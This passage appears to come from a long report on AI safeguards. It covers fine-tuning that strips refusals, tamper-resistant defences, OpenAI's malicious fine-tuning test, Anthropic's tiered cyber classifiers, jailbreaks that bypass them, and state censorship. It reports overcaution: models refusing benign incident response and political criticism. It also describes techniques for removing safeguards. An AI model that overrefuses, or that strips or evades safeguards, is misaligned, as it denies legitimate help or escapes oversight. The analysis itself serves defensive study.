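Inspecting a model's activations is no substitute for testing its behaviour. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado tracked a direction in the activations that other researchers had linked to refusal. Output matching left this direction almost unchanged in Mistral (a similarity of 0.976, where 1 means identical), yet the model answered 46.7% of harmful requests. Safety examples shifted the direction much further, to a similarity of 0.718, yet the model answered only 1.0% of them.

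If the tests show that the model now refuses fewer harmful requests, training it on a few dozen safety examples may restore the refusals, as Guo and colleagues found. In their experiments with Llama, this repair usually changed scores on general tests by less than four points, but one model lost 10.6 points on a reading test. The safety examples need to include harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, as well as refusals, and the company has to run all the tests again afterwards.

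Fine-tuning the main model doesn't change a separate guard classifier, so the classifier can still catch harmful outputs that the tests missed. But a guard that screens for violence and weapons may pass an answer that recommends the wrong dose of a medicine.

### Safeguards in open-weight models

Once someone has downloaded a model, the only safeguards left are those in its weights, so before releasing the model, the developer has to make those safeguards hard to remove.

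One approach rehearses the attack. During safety training, the software makes a temporary copy of the model, fine-tunes the copy on harmful data and measures how much safety it has lost. It then adjusts the original model so that the next copy will lose less:

$$\min_\theta \; L_{\text{useful}}(\theta) + \mathbb{E}_a\big[L_{\text{safety}}(a(\theta))\big]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, $a(\theta)$ for the parameters after a simulated attack $a$, and $\mathbb{E}_a$ for an average over many attacks. The first term keeps the model useful. Training this way takes a lot of computing because each step contains a smaller training run. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) reported safeguards that survived hundreds of steps of fine-tuning.

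Qi and colleagues soon found, in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), that modest changes to the fine-tuning set-up could defeat this defence and a similar one. This is a serious problem because a developer can't rehearse every attack a later user might try. *A Few Steps Further* (2026) examines why such defences erode as training goes on, and *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) uses larger-scale rehearsals.

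Results for different defences are also hard to compare because researchers have tested them in such different ways. *TamperBench* (2026) applies a common set of nine attacks to 21 open-weight models, some of which have special defences. A developer should give more weight to a defence that has survived attacks chosen by people other than its creators.

#### Leaving out the knowledge

The alternative is to keep the model from ever learning the dangerous material. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text related to biological threats from the pretraining data and trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on the rest. The filtering added less than 1% to the computation required, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats,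 over ten times as much as earlier defences had withstood.

Fine-tuning on a few hundred examples can remove a refusal because the model already has the knowledge it was refusing to share. If that knowledge was filtered out of the training data, an attacker has to find it and teach it to the model, which takes far more data and some expertise. The filtered models could still use dangerous information placed in the prompt, so a model connected to a search engine loses part of the protection. Filtering also does little to prevent harms that need no rare knowledge, such as harassment or fraud. Only the original developer can filter the data, at the start of an expensive training run, and the filter may also remove material that vaccine researchers need.

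Developers who filter training data have to decide whether to keep each document before training begins. A later method, described on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog*, aims to make removal more flexible. It confines dangerous knowledge to a subset of a model's parameters, so that the developer can remove it after training. The developer could then, in principle, keep the full model in-house and publish only the reduced one.

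### Fine-tuning for harm before release

In August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. The company had trained them to refuse harmful requests, but it knew that users could undo this training. Testing the released version would have shown only how an unmodified copy behaves. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) therefore fine-tuned the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, as a well-resourced attacker might. They made it as capable as they could in biology and hacking, and measured how capable it became.

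The modified model did worse than OpenAI's o3, a closed model that the company had rated below its "High" risk level in both fields. It may have slightly extended what open-weight models could do in biology, but it was not a substantial advance. These findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the models.

Before releasing an open-weight model, a developer can fine-tune a harmful version of it, as an attacker would. This is probably the most informative test such a developer can run. If the harmful version is dangerous, the developer can still hold the model back, which is impossible once people have copies. But the test gives only a lower limit on the risk, because someone else may later train the model better or connect it to better tools. When OpenAI ran this test, it was also judging its own model and had a commercial interest in releasing it.

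The comparison with other open models is a weaker argument for release than the comparison with o3. If every developer may go slightly beyond what is already available, risk can rise a lot over many releases, even if no single release looks important. A fixed limit on risk avoids that problem if the developer sets it at the right level.

### Who answers for a modified model

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models to produce technical documentation and a summary of the training data, among other duties. Providers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce "systemic" risks. When someone else fine-tunes such a model, it is not obvious who counts as the provider of the new version.

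Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligations for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a company that modifies a model becomes a provider itself only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative threshold is that the modification takes more than a third of the computation used to train the original model. If the company can't find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of $10^{25}$ operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of $10^{23}$ for any other. A company that becomes a provider in this way has duties only for the modification, such as documenting the new training data.

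Ordinary fine-tuning uses far less computation than the threshold. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token. Meta trained Llama-3.1-8B on about 15 trillion tokens, which took about $7 \times 10^{23}$ operations, so the threshold of one third is $2.4 \times 10^{23}$. A company that fine-tunes the model on 5,000 examples of 500 tokens, five times over, uses about $6 \times 10^{17}$ operations, or about 1/400,000 of the threshold. Yet in experiments by Guo and colleagues, full fine-tuning on 5,000 harmless examples made this model answer 71% of harmful requests unsafely.

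Computing power is easy to measure, and a threshold based on it spares thousands of small companies from duties designed for large developers. But the threshold is close to useless for identifying lost safeguards, because removing a model's refusals takes very little computing power. The guidelines call the threshold indicative, which leaves some room to argue that a modification below it has changed a model's systemic risk.

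A company below the threshold still has to meet the Act's requirements for high-risk systems if it uses the model in one, for example to screen job applicants. But someone who removes the refusals from a downloaded model and posts the result online will usually fall below the threshold.

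## One model with stricter and looser safeguards

A company that keeps its model on its own servers can give different customers different safeguards, which is impossible once people have downloaded the weights. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI did this for cybersecurity, and Anthropic also did it for biology. Anthropic runs one model behind stricter or looser classifiers. OpenAI also loosens classifiers for some customers, but gives those it trusts most a separate version fine-tuned to refuse less.

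### Why a fixed line fails

Much security work involves doing what an attacker would do, with permission. A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker could use, and an exploit is code that uses it. Security teams write exploits to find out how serious a flaw is and whether a repair has worked. Companies also hire penetration testers to break into their systems before criminals do. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) gives the example of a port scanner, a program that looks for ways into a network. An attacker could break in using the same scanner that a security team runs to find and close gaps.

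Useful biology research can also involve dangerous pathogens and toxins. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) points out that scientists have to grow a pathogen to make a live vaccine against it. The blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on toxic components of snake venom.

López-Ávila and colleagues could teach a model to separate propaganda from civics because the two kinds of request differed in wording. A defender and an attacker may send exactly the same words. Suppose a fraction $q$ of the people who send a particular request are attackers. Answering a defender brings a benefit $b$, and answering an attacker does harm $h$. Answering everyone is worthwhile on average only if

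$$(1-q)\,b > q\,h$$

If $h$ is 1,000 times $b$, the provider should refuse once more than about one sender in 1,000 is an attacker. Suppose attackers make up one in 200 of the anonymous users who ask for a certain exploit, but only one in 20,000 of the users whose employer the provider has checked. The provider should refuse the anonymous users and answer the others, even though their requests are identical. No classifier that reads only the text can tell the two groups apart. Adding "I am a penetration tester" to the request hardly helps, since attackers can type it too.

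The harm $h$ should also count only what the attacker couldn't have done with other tools. So $h$ falls as other freely available models improve, and an answer that was too dangerous to give last year may add no harm now.

### Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released one underlying model under two names. Everyone could use Claude Fable 5, which had classifiers for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy its abilities into another model. Claude Mythos 5, which had the cybersecurity safeguards lifted, went only to members of Project Glasswing, a group of organisations that defend important software and infrastructure.

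Anthropic later published the four categories that it trains Fable 5's cyber classifiers to distinguish:

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment in Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems, removing stolen data from a network | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models can't find | Block until Anthropic can better check who is asking |
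| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large share |
| Benign | Secure coding, debugging, analysing logs, responding to an attack, taking malware apart to study it | Allow |

Anthropic concedes that defenders regularly do some of the prohibited work, such as testing whether an intruder could avoid detection, but it blocks that work because it thinks attackers would gain far more from it than defenders would.

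Finding flaws appears in two categories, depending on whether other models could find the same flaw. This follows the logic of $h$, but a request can then change category because a rival company releases a better model. It's also awkward for a classifier, which would have to estimate how hard a flaw is to find, often before anyone has found it.

### The safety margin and the fallback

Classifiers make mistakes, and jailbreaks can lower the score of a harmful request. Anthropic therefore sets the threshold low enough to block a band of probably harmless requests, called the safety margin. Suppose harmful requests normally score at least 0.7, and a jailbreak lowers the score by 0.3. A threshold of 0.7 would let the jailbreak through, while a threshold just below 0.4 would stop it. The lower threshold would also block every harmless request that scores between 0.4 and 0.7.

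Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) uses the margin to grade jailbreaks. A minor jailbreak gets an answer that the classifier should have blocked but that probably can't hurt anybody. A narrow harmful jailbreak gets a specific kind of dangerous help, and a universal one gets a whole class of it. With a wider margin, more of the successful jailbreaks will be minor.

Fable 5 had a much larger cyber margin than any earlier Claude model. At launch, Anthropic blocked almost everything in biology. It says that working on a more precise classifier first would have delayed the model by weeks or months, including for people with no interest in biology.

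When a classifier blocks a request, the software tells the user and sends the request to a weaker model (Claude Opus 4.8 at launch). The inequality above shows why this can be better than refusing. Suppose the weaker model gives a defender 60% of the stronger model's benefit but an attacker only 2% of its dangerous help. The ratio of benefit to harm is then 30 times higher, and the provider in the earlier example could answer all its anonymous users. This works only if the weaker model is less dangerous and doesn't refuse the request itself.

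At launch, the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, but that average includes many people who never ask about security. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, told the trade publication CSO that the system had moved even routine incident response and basic forensic work away from Fable 5. Anthropic lists such work as benign.

For a later version, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports scores of 60.9% for Mythos 5.1 and 55.8% for Fable 5.1 on a test of long coding tasks. The two have the same weights, so the safeguards presumably lowered Fable's score by about five points, even though Opus 4.8 took over the cyber tasks that the classifiers blocked.

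Before the launch, outsiders spent more than 1,000 hours attacking the classifiers in a bug bounty and found no universal jailbreak. The UK's AI Security Institute made some progress towards one in a short test. Anthropic said at the time that no model was likely to be completely resistant to jailbreaks. Three days later, the US government had to decide how much a partial failure mattered.

### The June 2026 export controls

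Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called US officials on the evening of Thursday 11 June about a report describing how its researchers had got past Fable 5's safeguards. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

On Friday, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at the company told Axios that the government called at 1 pm and gave it 90 minutes. The formal order arrived at 5:21 pm. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the order placed export controls on both models and barred all foreign nationals from using them, including those who worked at Anthropic. The company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.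 Users had lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 pm.

The two sides disagreed about how serious the reported bypass was. Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. When Anthropic tested other models, several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit. By Anthropic's account, the bypass had reached only the safety margin.

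Katie Moussouris, head of the security firm Luta Security, read the report at Anthropic's request. She told Axios that the researchers had found the flaws by asking ordinary defensive questions and that the government had overreacted. But a person familiar with the government's thinking complained of a "lack of seriousness". This person said Anthropic could have avoided the order by fixing the problem or pausing access, but had dismissed the problem as an isolated case.

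Anthropic argued that every safeguard in the industry has narrow gaps of this kind, so recalling a model whenever someone finds one would stop almost all new releases. An official told Axios that other models weren't capable enough to worry the government. That answers part of the argument, because the same gap matters more in a more capable model. But it doesn't explain why this particular gap was dangerous if weaker, publicly available models could do the same work.

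Anthropic worked with the government to train a new classifier on the behaviour described in the report. It blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but it also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. On 26 June, the government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

The 99% figure is less impressive than it looks, because a classifier should block a technique it has just learned from, and the figure doesn't measure how well it would block the next one. If Anthropic's account is right, the company also made Fable 5 worse for honest programmers to stop answers that were unlikely to hurt anyone. That may have been reasonable if it got the model back, but it gives every AI developer a reason to block too much. Officials had no agreed way to tell a minor jailbreak from a serious one,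 and Anthropic, which assured them this one was minor, had a lot of money at stake.

Anthropic has since proposed a severity scale for cyber jailbreaks, from 0 to 4, which it is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The score depends on how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use and how easily others could find it. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools gets 0 whatever its other scores. In one example, a jailbroken model finds Log4Shell, a flaw that became public in December 2021. The jailbreak would have been serious before then, but it would score 0 today because every scanner detects the flaw.

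Based on Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's technique would rank at or near the bottom of this scale. Governments would probably find a common scale useful, though they might want someone other than the developers to do the scoring.

### Fewer blocks from August to November

Anthropic then began to shrink the safety margin. In August, after consulting experts inside and outside the company, it rewrote the biology classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in much more detail. In its tests, the retrained classifier caused about 85% fewer biology-related fallbacks. People could now ask Fable 5 about lab results, symptoms and schoolwork. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, by then Claude Opus 5, so professional biologists gained little.

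Fable 5.1 followed in September. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, could expect about 60% fewer interventions per session from the cyber classifiers. Anthropic had made the classifiers more precise, but it had also begun to let Fable find vulnerabilities, while still blocking exploits and penetration testing.

Fable 5.2 came out on 9 November. Anamarija Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, reports that Anthropic's early tests showed about 55% fewer blocks than with 5.1, including about 60% fewer in cybersecurity and 40% fewer in biology. If the two cyber reductions compound, Fable 5.2 intervenes on cybersecurity about 16% as often as Fable 5 did (0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16). This is a rough estimate at best, because Anthropic measured the two reductions on different sets of products.

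A fall in blocks doesn't show that a classifier has improved. The company may have raised the threshold or changed the rules, as it did for vulnerabilities in September. Suppose a classifier blocks 1,000 requests, ten of them from real attackers, and an update reduces the total to 450. The update is a clear improvement if those 450 still include all ten attackers, but if they include only five, it has let half the attackers through. Blocks fall by 55% in both cases. The count of blocks therefore can't support Anthropic's more important claim, that Fable 5.2's safeguards are as robust as those of 5.1.

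Anthropic also had a commercial reason to loosen its safeguards. Joseph Perla, whose company routes requests between AI models, told Axios that his users wanted to depend less on Claude, partly because of the safeguards' interventions (*Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026).

### OpenAI's permissive models

OpenAI had started its own programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February 2026. In April, OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) announced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 fine-tuned to refuse less in legitimate security work. It could also check compiled programs for malware and flaws without the source code. Its training reverses part of the safety tuning, much as the attacks described earlier do, but the developer does this on purpose, for one field, and decides who can use the result.

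GPT-5.5-Cyber followed on 7 May. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) sets out three levels of access:

- Anyone can use GPT-5.5 with its standard safeguards.
- Verified defenders can use GPT-5.5 with fewer refusals from its classifiers, for work such as reviewing code, analysing malware and checking that a repair works.
- A small group with stronger identity checks can use GPT-5.5-Cyber for penetration testing and similar work, where even verified defenders would otherwise still run into refusals.

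OpenAI's verified defenders therefore get the same model as other users with looser classifiers, much as Anthropic's do. The only exception is GPT-5.5-Cyber. OpenAI said it had trained the initial version mainly to be more permissive and didn't expect that version to beat GPT-5.5 on every cyber test.

A June update was meant to be more capable as well. According to Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model*, it scored 85.6% on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can reproduce known vulnerabilities, compared with 81.8% for GPT-5.5. Part of that gap may come from fewer refusals, since a model that declines a task presumably fails it.

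Because fine-tuning has side effects, loosening a model in one field may loosen it in others. A model that has learned to write exploits for penetration testers might become more likely to write them for people who don't mention authorisation, or to help with harmful requests unrelated to security. OpenAI's two announcements include no figures on this. It would be worth testing the cyber models and the standard version on harmful requests from every other field and comparing the results.

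### What each design changes

| | Mythos 5 | GPT-5.5-Cyber |
|---|---|---|
| Difference from the public model | Looser classifiers, same weights | Weights trained to refuse less |
| Withdrawing one customer's access | Restore the stricter classifiers | Return the customer to GPT-5.5 |
| Correcting a behaviour for everyone | Retrain a classifier | Retrain the model or add a classifier |
| Stolen login | Attacker faces fewer checks | Attacker gets a more willing model |
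| Stolen weights of the public model | The thief also has Mythos 5 | The thief has a model that refuses more |

Both companies can withdraw access quickly. Anthropic switched off both its models within about five hours of the June order, and either company could cut off a single customer more easily.

Repairs are harder to compare. Anthropic had a new classifier tested and approved 18 days after the order. OpenAI released GPT-5.5-Cyber 23 days after GPT-5.4-Cyber, so fine-tuning a permissive model doesn't take long either. But OpenAI has to check the whole model again after each round of fine-tuning, while Anthropic has to check only the new classifier.

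Using the same weights for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 limits which refusals Anthropic can train. Mythos 5 has to help penetration testers, so Anthropic can't simply train the shared weights to refuse penetration testing. It can train refusals for things that users of neither model should get, such as ransomware. For high-risk dual-use work such as penetration testing, Fable 5 probably depends much more on its classifiers than on trained refusals, so someone who bypasses them has fewer layers left to defeat. OpenAI can train GPT-5.5 to refuse such work because it has a separate model for the people who need it.

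Neither company's classifiers would restrict someone who stole the weights. A stolen copy of the public GPT-5.5 would still have its trained refusals, but a little fine-tuning could remove them, as it has in earlier experiments on open models. Those refusals therefore give GPT-5.5 only a small advantage over Fable 5 against anyone skilled enough to steal and run such a model.

#### Stolen and shared accounts

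A stolen login is a more likely kind of leak, and both companies have tightened their rules to guard against it. Since June, individual users of OpenAI's most permissive models have needed a login that resists phishing, in which a fake page or message tricks people into giving away their passwords. OpenAI may also restrict these models for customers who don't let it keep any records, because it couldn't see what they were doing.

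Anthropic requires everyone in its equivalent, the Cyber Verification Program, to accept data retention. *Anthropic, Cyber Verification Program 3단계 개편* (2026), a Korean summary of the rules, adds that members with the lowest level of access have until 15 December 2026 to switch to phishing-resistant logins and stop using API keys. An API key is a string of characters that lets a program use an account without anyone logging in, so anyone who copies one can use the account from anywhere.

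These rules don't prevent a verified employee from misusing the model, or a company from passing its access on. OpenAI itself allows some passing on of access through its Daybreak Cyber Partner Program, which lets security vendors build GPT-5.5 with trusted access into the services they sell. OpenAI then has to rely on the vendors to know their customers.

Anthropic also limits access by task. Its business customers can use Mythos 5.2 without joining the verification programme, but only through Claude Security, a product that scans code for flaws, suggests repairs and tracks whether the customer has made them. Someone who stole a Claude Security login could scan code they wanted to attack, if they had a copy, but they would have to do the rest of the attack without Mythos. For companies that only want to fix their own software, this seems safer than a looser general-purpose model, and it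 takes less paperwork.

### Blocked defenders and open-weight models

When rogue AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, its security team had to work through 17,600 records of the intrusion. The team asked Claude Opus and Fable to analyse the attackers' commands and code, but the models mostly refused. The engineers instead used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model they ran on their own machines, according to TechTarget's *Security vendors turn to multi-model, open AI to bypass guardrails* (2026).

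This is a serious failure by Anthropic's own standards, because its list describes responding to an attack and studying malware as benign. The fallback didn't help, because Opus refused too. Trusted access would help a security team that had applied in advance, but many companies don't discover that they need it until an attack has begun.

Security vendors are building products that can switch to another model when one refuses. Fifteen of them formed the Agentic SOC Alliance in July to promote interchangeable models. Refusals aren't their only reason to use several models. Palo Alto Networks found that no single model detected more than 40% of the vulnerabilities in its tests, and that the models' findings overlapped surprisingly little.

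Attackers can switch to open-weight models just as defenders can. In September 2026, Oathout and colleagues at Scale AI, which tests models for developers, gave six models the same 1,849 requests for help with cyberattacks. People had written the requests using 20 tactics for getting a model to cooperate. Another language model counted a response as a violation if it served an attack and was specific enough to act on. The worst model, which was open-weight, produced violations on 44% of the requests. All the closed frontier models stayed below 16%, and the best two stayed below 1%.

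Oathout and colleagues conclude that a frontier model protects no one by refusing to explain a port scanner, because the developer who asked gets no help and an attacker can get the explanation elsewhere. This is clearly right for port scanners. For the hardest work, it depends on how capable the other models are, and the test measured only how often models answered. A strong model that answers 1% of such requests could enable more damage than a weak one that answers 44%. The test also used single-message requests, whereas a serious attacker would probably use a model as an agent over many steps.

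The argument for strict safeguards therefore weakens as open-weight models catch up. Anthropic already accounts for this by classing a flaw as low-risk if other widely available models can find it. The safeguards may still be worth having in the months before open-weight models catch up, if defenders use that time to fix the flaws the stronger model finds. But defenders need the stronger model quickly to do this, so a slow or narrow trusted-access programme wastes much of the benefit.

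### Figures from the companies

Nearly every number about these safeguards comes from the company that built them, including the 5% of sessions, the 99% block rate and the later falls in blocks. Even the results of outside testing mostly reach the public through Anthropic. For example, Anthropic says that researchers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. Only the companies can see the traffic, so outsiders can't count how often a classifier interrupts real users.

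Outsiders can test the product. Researchers can submit cyber jailbreaks to Anthropic's programme on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws, which should turn up false negatives. There is less incentive to collect false positives systematically, but the accounts from Lee and Hugging Face suggest that somebody should. An independent group could write a few thousand requests like those that hospitals, banks and security teams ordinarily make, and publish how many each new version blocks. The group would need to keep the requests private so that developers couldn't train on them.

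### Who decides who is trusted

Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes AI companies' new power to help decide which defenders get the best tools. A security firm that can't get Mythos may lose business to one that can, even if its own staff are better.

OpenAI says it isn't "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". Instead, it uses objective criteria, such as identity checks, and automates them so that nobody picks favourites. This is fairer than a private list, but OpenAI still chooses the criteria. An identity check establishes who somebody is, which is only indirect evidence of what they'll do, but it does make misuse riskier for anyone who doesn't want to be linked to it.

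Anthropic began with a hand-picked group and has since moved closer to OpenAI's approach. It merged its earlier schemes into three levels of access, as described in *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (October 2026). Independent researchers and volunteers who maintain open-source software can apply for the lowest level, Defense Access, which covers defensive work such as analysing malware. Only organisations can get Red Team Access, which covers penetration testing, so freelance testers, who do a good deal of this work, are excluded unless they join a firm. Anthropic also developed a separate life sciences programme with the US government, which gives some researchers looser biology safeguards.

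The government has also become a gatekeeper. In June, it approved the return of Mythos 5 to particular organisations, and an official told Axios that any model at that level or above would have to go through the administration. One person familiar with the matter called this a "de-facto licensing regime". Anthropic says governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law.

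Such a process would at least require reasons for where the line is drawn. The June order drew it at nationality, which shut out foreign defenders as well as foreign attackers. If Anthropic had been able to enforce the order selectively, American criminals would have kept their access to Fable 5.

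## The same methods used for censorship, commercial protection and harmful design

Training examples teach a guard classifier what to flag and a model what to refuse, and developers can choose them to protect patients, a ruling party or a company's market share.

### A classifier for political speech

Chinese rules from 2023 require every generative AI service to uphold "Socialist Core Values". Global Voices (2025) reports that an institute under a Chinese ministry later built an "AI Safety Benchmark" of 400,000 prompts. The benchmark covers political correctness as well as users' privacy and psychological well-being, so a good score partly measures political obedience.

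In March 2025, TechCrunch reported on a leaked Chinese dataset for teaching a language model to flag sensitive content. According to Global Voices, it holds 133,000 pieces of content, with prompts for the model to classify and rank them. The 38 categories range from sport and culture to contentious politics. Nobody has established who compiled the dataset. The leak is evidence that somebody was building such a system, but it doesn't show how well the system worked.

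The procedure is much like the one behind Roblox Guard, but the policy is different, and what happens after a flag probably is too. Roblox wants to block the message, while the leaked dataset seems to be mainly for monitoring public opinion. A score that picks out complaints about officials can also help officials find the people who complained.

Older censorship relied on keyword filters and on thousands of people reading posts. A language model can recognise a complaint from its meaning, even if the complaint avoids the filter's keywords. Xiao Qiang, who studies Chinese censorship at UC Berkeley, told reporters that a model trained this way would make state control of information more efficient and more fine-grained. Classifiers that read a policy at run time would make censorship even less work, because the censor could target posts about a new scandal by editing a paragraph of the policy.

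### Political refusals in the weights

Chinese developers also build political limits into the models themselves. *DeepSeek-R1 Uncensored* describes the methods as similar to those Western companies use for alignment, such as training on human ratings. In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) studied these limits in R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek that anyone can download. They collected 10,030 questions that R1 censored but that three other models treated as harmless. The comparison with other models matters because an earlier collection of prompts about China was a poor test of censorship. Many of its prompts asked for something dangerous, and OpenAI's o3-mini-high also declined about 83% of them.

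In 97.3% of the cases, R1 gave a stock statement of the official position instead of refusing, so an audit that counted only refusals would have missed nearly all of the censorship. R1 also summarised and translated articles on the same subjects without censorship, which suggests that direct questions triggered the censorship it had learned in training.

Adding R1's censorship to another model took very little data. Naseh and colleagues mixed R1's censored answers about Taiwan into 1,000 ordinary reasoning examples and fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on them. With 30 censored answers, the model censored 191 of 200 new questions about Taiwan, and its scores in maths and science barely changed. Ten plain refusals led to censorship more often than ten stock statements did (98.5% against 82%). Bianchi and colleagues needed a few hundred examples to make a model safer, though they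 were trying to cover a far wider range of requests. The censorship in Naseh's model also spread to sensitive subjects other than Taiwan, much as safety-tuned models also refuse some harmless questions.

Fine-tuning can change the political slant of a model's answers without training it to avoid any topic. In an experiment reported by Fortune (2026), researchers trained Meta's Llama 2 13B on 6,400 news items scripted by the Chinese state, and the model's answers became more favourable to Beijing.

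Some Chinese censorship is applied outside the model's weights. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, refused only 13 of the 10,030 questions when Naseh and colleagues ran a downloaded copy, but was much stricter on Alibaba's own website. Downloading QwQ therefore avoids most of the censorship, while a downloaded copy of R1 is still censored.

#### The same request in two countries

*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes political refusals from general caution by changing only the place names and the name of the government in a request. All the requests concerned lawful, non-violent political activity. The table gives the share of requests that each group of four models refused in English.

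| Developers | Set in China | Set in a foreign democracy | Set in an invented place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| American | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |

Kimi, a Chinese model, gave a practical plan for organising a petition in a Canadian city. When the researchers asked about Chinese cities instead, Kimi declined and pointed to official channels.

The Chinese models also refused requests to organise people more often than requests to express an opinion (59.7% against 32.6%). This held even for rallies in support of the government (53.7% against 23.6%). Earlier research on Chinese social media found the same priority among censors, who tolerated a good deal of criticism but deleted posts that might bring people together.

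The models still refused 42% of requests that criticised a government without organising anybody. When asked to classify such requests, the three models that always did so recognised 95.2% of them as not mobilising anyone. This looks like over-refusal if the censor wanted to block only organisers. Liu and colleagues point out that it may even harm the state, since rulers can learn from criticism what is going wrong.

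The matched requests are strong evidence that the word "China" changes the answer, but they don't show why. Regulation, training data and legal caution could all contribute, and American models show a weaker version of the same pattern. The researchers also counted blocks by the provider's platform as refusals, so we can't tell from the figures how much of the effect comes from the models' weights. When the requests were in Chinese, the gap in refusals between China and elsewhere was much smaller, partly because the models deflected questions more often than they refused them.

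*Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (2025) found that the country in question made no difference to refusals. However, it drew its prompts from existing collections of controversial and censored material, and matched pairs of prompts that differ only in the country would better isolate the country's effect. It also found that Llama 3.1 was sensitive to political contexts and PromptGuard was not, as one would expect, since Meta trained PromptGuard to detect jailbreaks rather than political content.

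Censorship can also look like safety in a benchmark. *InfoOps Bench* (2026) tests whether models will help with propaganda campaigns, and Chinese models complied less than most Western ones. The paper also tested 50 factual claims critical of China, such as that the army violently suppressed the Tiananmen Square protests. It concluded that political censorship explained part of the apparent restraint of two Chinese labs' models. Claude Opus 5, by contrast, complied more often with the claims about China (83%) than with harmless political ones (70%).

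### Removing the political refusals

In February 2025, the AI search company Perplexity released R1 1776, a version of R1 that it had trained further to remove the censorship. The company identified about 300 censored topics and built a training set of 40,000 prompts about them in several languages. The same method can strip out safety refusals. In both cases, the new examples pair requests the model would have declined with real answers, and only the choice of requests differs. The release benefited readers who wanted to know about Tiananmen and reduced the Chinese government's control over a model that its rules had shaped.

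The training did what Perplexity intended. Perplexity's *R1 1776* reports that the retrained model scored about as well as the original on reasoning, and Naseh and colleagues found no censorship in the retrained model's answers to their 10,030 questions.

R1 1776's accuracy is less certain. Naseh and colleagues asked two OpenAI models to compare its answers to 600 of those questions with answers obtained by jailbreaking the original R1. The judges preferred the original's facts in 58% and 62.5% of cases. One R1 1776 answer wrongly described the dissident Qin Yongmin as a student leader of the 1989 protests. The percentages measure the judges' preferences, not error rates, and the researchers had devised the jailbreak that produced the original's answers. Still, training a model to answer every question on a topic may also teach it to answer when it lacks the relevant information.

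The refusals weren't entirely gone either. Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, tested a 70-billion-parameter version of R1 1776 at full precision and with each parameter rounded to 8 bits to save memory. The full-precision form refused none of ten politically sensitive groups of topics, and the rounded form refused all ten. Perplexity had evaluated the first but was selling access to the second, a problem it fixed by 8 April 2025. Rounding changes each parameter only slightly, so the fine-tuning had probably suppressed the refusals by a narrow margin without removing what produced them.

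#### Whether the other safeguards survived

Perplexity tested its model for censorship and reasoning, but reported nothing on its release page about requests for weapons or fraud. Rager and colleagues list topics that the rounded form still refused, including weapons, self-harm and scams. This is only mildly reassuring, because the rounded form had regained its political refusals and may have regained safety refusals in the same way. The result is therefore weak evidence about the full-precision model.

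There is some reason to expect that Perplexity's fine-tuning made R1 1776 less safe than R1. Wang, Hu and colleagues weakened a model's safety by training it on harmless requests that it used to refuse, and Perplexity's dataset consisted largely of such requests. R1 also started out less safe than some models. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) rates the model's safety as moderate and warns that further fine-tuning could compromise it. A proper test would give R1 and R1 1776 the same harmful requests at the same precision.

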